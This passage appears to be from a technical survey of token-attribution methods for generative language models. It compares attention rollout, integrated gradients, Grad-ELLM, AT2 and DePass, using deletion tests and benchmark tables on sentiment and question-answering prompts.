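One-way attention is a particular problem for attention rollout, which adds up all the routes from a token to the output. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculate in *RIFT* that a 28-layer model has 28 routes to the last position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Rollout therefore tends to favour early tokens, whatever they mean. On four Qwen and Llama models, Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens in retrieval and question-answering prompts and measured the effect on the answer. A score based only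 on each token's strongest route had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these effects and beat rollout on every dataset.

### Which output, and which tokens?

Besides the review, the prompt contains an instruction that lists both possible answers. Deleting "Negative" from the instruction could lower the probability of that reply more than deleting any word of the review. That result would be correct, but it would not help someone who wants to know which words of the review mattered.

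Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until one has settled five choices. For a sentiment prompt, they could be:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Score to explain | The logit of "Negative" |
| What stays fixed | The instruction and the formatting tokens |
| Output to explain | The first token of the reply |
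| Generation process | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Tokens that can receive credit | The tokens of the review |

When a model writes a longer reply, the words it has already generated also get importance scores. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so they can rightly get high scores. But if the question is which word of the prompt led to "noir", the answer is "black". Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to read the high scores for "Le chien est" as an answer to that question.

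To measure the problem, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, using 120 short factual questions as prompts. The question received 25% of the total attribution (ignoring signs), the tokens the model had already generated 29%, the system prompt 10% and the formatting tokens 36%. The split would differ for a long review with a one-word reply, but the formatting tokens could still receive a large share.

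Leaving the generated tokens out of a finished heat map isn't enough, because how they are treated during scoring also affects the prompt tokens' scores. Nguyen recomputed the scores with the generated tokens fixed at their real values along the whole path from the baseline, instead of starting them at zero like the other tokens. The new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.63 with the old one, and almost half of the top five tokens changed.

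The choice of score matters about as much. Rankings based on the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token had correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. The gradient of the log-probability is

∂ ln p_y / ∂x = ∂z_y / ∂x − Σ p_w × ∂z_w / ∂x, summed over all tokens w

where z is a logit and p a probability. A word that raises every logit equally gets credit if one explains the logit, but none if one explains the log-probability. In a sentiment prompt, a word that makes both "Positive" and "Negative" more likely could rank high on the logit without favouring either verdict.

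When several replies would be acceptable, one can also explain the whole distribution over next tokens. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) find the direction of change in the output that alters this distribution most, then score each token by how strongly a small change to its embedding could shift the output in that direction. This score and a related one for the model's confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 token-removal settings.

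A deletion test has to follow the choices made when computing the attribution scores. Nguyen's rule is to remove only tokens that can receive credit, not the fixed ones, and measure the chosen score for the original output. If the model wrote a new reply after each deletion, the test would measure something different.

In such a test on OLMoE, integrated gradients beat random orders on 91% of the targets when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked tokens first. It beat them on 78% in an insertion test, which restores the top-ranked tokens first. A worthless ranking would win about half the time, so the method's scores are informative. But the percentages don't show how large the wins were. The test could also remove the model's own earlier tokens, so the result doesn't show how well the method ranks the words of the prompt alone.

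The rankings did well even though the scores did not satisfy completeness, which requires them to sum to the change in the logit. The median gap between the sum and the actual change was 121% of that change with 50 steps and still 47% with 200, because OLMoE can switch sub-networks abruptly along the path. The size of the gap was only weakly related to the deletion result (correlation −0.26), so completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful.

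### Grad-ELLM, a descendant of Grad-CAM

Huang and Chan designed Grad-ELLM for generative models. Like Grad-CAM, it weights the channels of a layer by their gradients. It works on the attention step at the last position of the prompt, whose output o is a weighted sum of the value vectors vᵢ of all the tokens:

w_c = ∂z / ∂o[c]

scoreᵢ = Σ ReLU(λᵢ × Σ w_c × vᵢ[c]), with the inner sum over channels c and the outer sum over the selected layers

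Here z is the logit of the next token, w_c is the weight of channel c, and λᵢ depends on how well token i's key matches the query at the last position. Suppose a layer has two channels with weights 1 and −0.5. If "dull" has λ = 0.8 and the values (2, 1), its score is 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2. If "fine" has λ = 0.9 and the values (0.5, 2), the product is 0.9 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.45, which the ReLU turns into zero.

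When a model generates text, the gradient comes from a single position, so Grad-CAM doesn't need to average over positions, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens. But the score covers only each position's direct effect on the last position. If "not" affects the reply by changing the vector at "good", the score attributes that effect to "good".

Huang and Chan also replace the model's attention weights. Softmax turns similarities of 5, 3 and 1 into weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Grad-ELLM instead rescales the similarities linearly to 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives more tokens a noticeable score, but these are no longer the weights the model used.

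They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with 2,000 texts each from IMDB and SST-2. In the deletion test, they removed the top-ranked tokens in steps of 5% and measured how often the model's answer changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input, and value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vector to zero.

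| Method | Llama, IMDB | Llama, SST-2 | Mistral, IMDB | Mistral, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.173 | 0.301 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.282 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.230 | 0.317 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.272 | 0.355 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.242 | 0.349 |

Grad-ELLM beats random deletion in every column, but plain attention from the last layer beats them both and takes the same time as Grad-ELLM, about 0.3 seconds per review. Value zeroing takes 45 seconds or more. Integrated gradients does worse than random deletion in three columns, though it ran with only 16 steps, below the recommended minimum of 20.

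Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker deletion results to its many similar scores, because a little noise can change their order. When Grad-ELLM uses the model's own attention weights, its result for Llama on IMDB rises from 0.215 to 0.252, which fits this explanation. Using those weights makes little difference for Mistral.

They put more weight on their π-Soft measures. On π-Soft-NC, which removes high-scoring tokens, Grad-ELLM has the best average over five datasets for both models. For Llama, it averages 0.919, and DeepLIFT is second with 0.887. That lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, below attention and value zeroing at 0.57.

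The sentiment results are closer still. For Llama on SST-2, Grad-ELLM comes first with 0.315, but random scores reach 0.312. For Mistral on SST-2, random scores come first with 0.466, ahead of Grad-ELLM's 0.431 and every other attribution method. Because random scores can come first on this measure, it gives only weak support for any method on SST-2.

No method scores best in every setting on π-Soft-NS, which keeps the high-scoring tokens. Value zeroing scores best in three of the four sentiment settings, and attention scores best in the fourth.

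Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in tuning. Huang and Chan tried adding up 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and kept the number that did best on the π-Soft measures for each dataset and model. Using every layer wasn't always best. They ran most of the other methods with default settings, so some of Grad-ELLM's small leads may come from this tuning.

### Attention that readjusts and attention held fixed

When a test removes "wonderful" from a prompt, the model recomputes its attention and shifts the weight from "wonderful" to other words. If the review also contains "superb", the model may rely more on that word and give the same answer. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing. Attention also shifts this way in ordinary deletion tests on BERT.

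Their alternative, fixed routing, saves the attention weights from the original prompt and reuses them after the removal. "Superb" then gets no more attention than before, so it can't compensate for the missing "wonderful" in this way. This test comes closer to measuring what "wonderful" contributed to the original run, while the usual test measures whether the model could do without it.

The two versions can rank methods differently. For Llama, Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC of the nine methods when attention could readjust, but ranked seventh when attention was fixed. Value zeroing ranked first with fixed attention. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM ranked first in both versions. Anyone comparing methods should therefore say which version they used. Fixing attention requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done on models available only through a company's interface.

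### AT2: learning from deletions in advance

Averaging the attention weights of all heads works for some generative models and fails for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives every head h in every layer l a coefficient θ and scores token i by

scoreᵢ = Σ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(i), summed over all layers and heads

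where Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that the head pays to the token while the model writes the passage to explain. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 examples and hide a random half or so of the tokens 32 times in each. They then adjust the coefficients until the scores predict how the probability of the original reply changes.

AT2 uses LIME's idea but does the fitting once instead of for every text. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run. A linear model fitted separately to each text needs at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 takes less computation in total after about 2,000 texts.

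Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers to questions. They removed the five highest-scored tokens or sentences and measured how much the log-probability of each sentence in the reply fell. They used log-probability because the probability of a whole sentence is usually tiny. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradient length, and did about as well as linear models fitted to each text, which needed many more runs. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

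AT2 is trained with the same kind of removal that this test uses to score it, which helps its results. But it is trained on other texts, so unlike Contrast-CAT's filter, it can't search each review for tokens that happen to disrupt the model.

The coefficients show no layer that is best in general. In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they are spread over the whole network. These results don't support the rule of starting two thirds of the way up, which came from two sweeps of IBA on BERT.

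A more serious limitation for one-word verdicts is that AT2 gives each token the same score whether the reply is "Positive" or "Negative", because the model computes its attention before it chooses between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention contributes to the whole predicted distribution, not just the chosen token. AT2 can find words that matter to the verdict, but it can't show which verdict they support.

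### DePass: dividing one run among the tokens

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, need neither training nor deletions to compute their scores. They split every hidden vector into parts, one per input token, and follow the parts through the network:

1. At the start, each position's vector consists only of its own token's part.
2. In each attention step, move the parts between positions using the original attention weights.
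3. In each feed-forward step, divide the output of every unit among the parts, giving more to those that match the unit's input weights better.
4. After the last layer, multiply each part at the last position by the output weights of the target token.

DePass's scores add up to the target's logit. For "The capital of France is", with "Paris" as the target, the scores total about 17.1, of which "capital" gets 8.94 and "France" 5.06. If the target is "known", they get 6.00 and 1.80. Because its scores depend on the target, DePass, unlike AT2, can give "wonderful" different scores for "Positive" and "Negative".

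Scores that add up to the logit don't guarantee a good ranking, because step 3 can divide the output in several ways. Hong and colleagues compared three rules for dividing it, all of which produce scores with the same total, on short factual prompts with Llama-2-7B. Removing the top 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 80.8% of its original value under the rule they chose, and by 64.8% and 59.4% under the other two.

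Removing the top tokens chosen by DePass also caused larger drops than removing those chosen by integrated gradients, attention rollout and other gradient and attention methods. When only the top tokens remained, the methods did about equally well, with attention slightly ahead. These prompts are a sentence or two long and often depend on one or two words, so the results may not hold for film reviews.

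DePass holds attention fixed, so it can't credit a word for changing what the model attends to. If "but" makes the model attend more to the clause after it, DePass credits the effect to the words in that clause.

Without a direct comparison, it's hard to say whether AT2 or DePass ranks tokens better, but they clearly differ in training and memory requirements. DePass needs no training, so it suits someone with a few texts to explain. Its memory use grows quickly with text length, since a 292-token review needs up to 292 parts at every position. When the parts don't fit in memory, Hong and colleagues process them in groups, which takes longer. AT2 stores one coefficient per head, regardless of text length.
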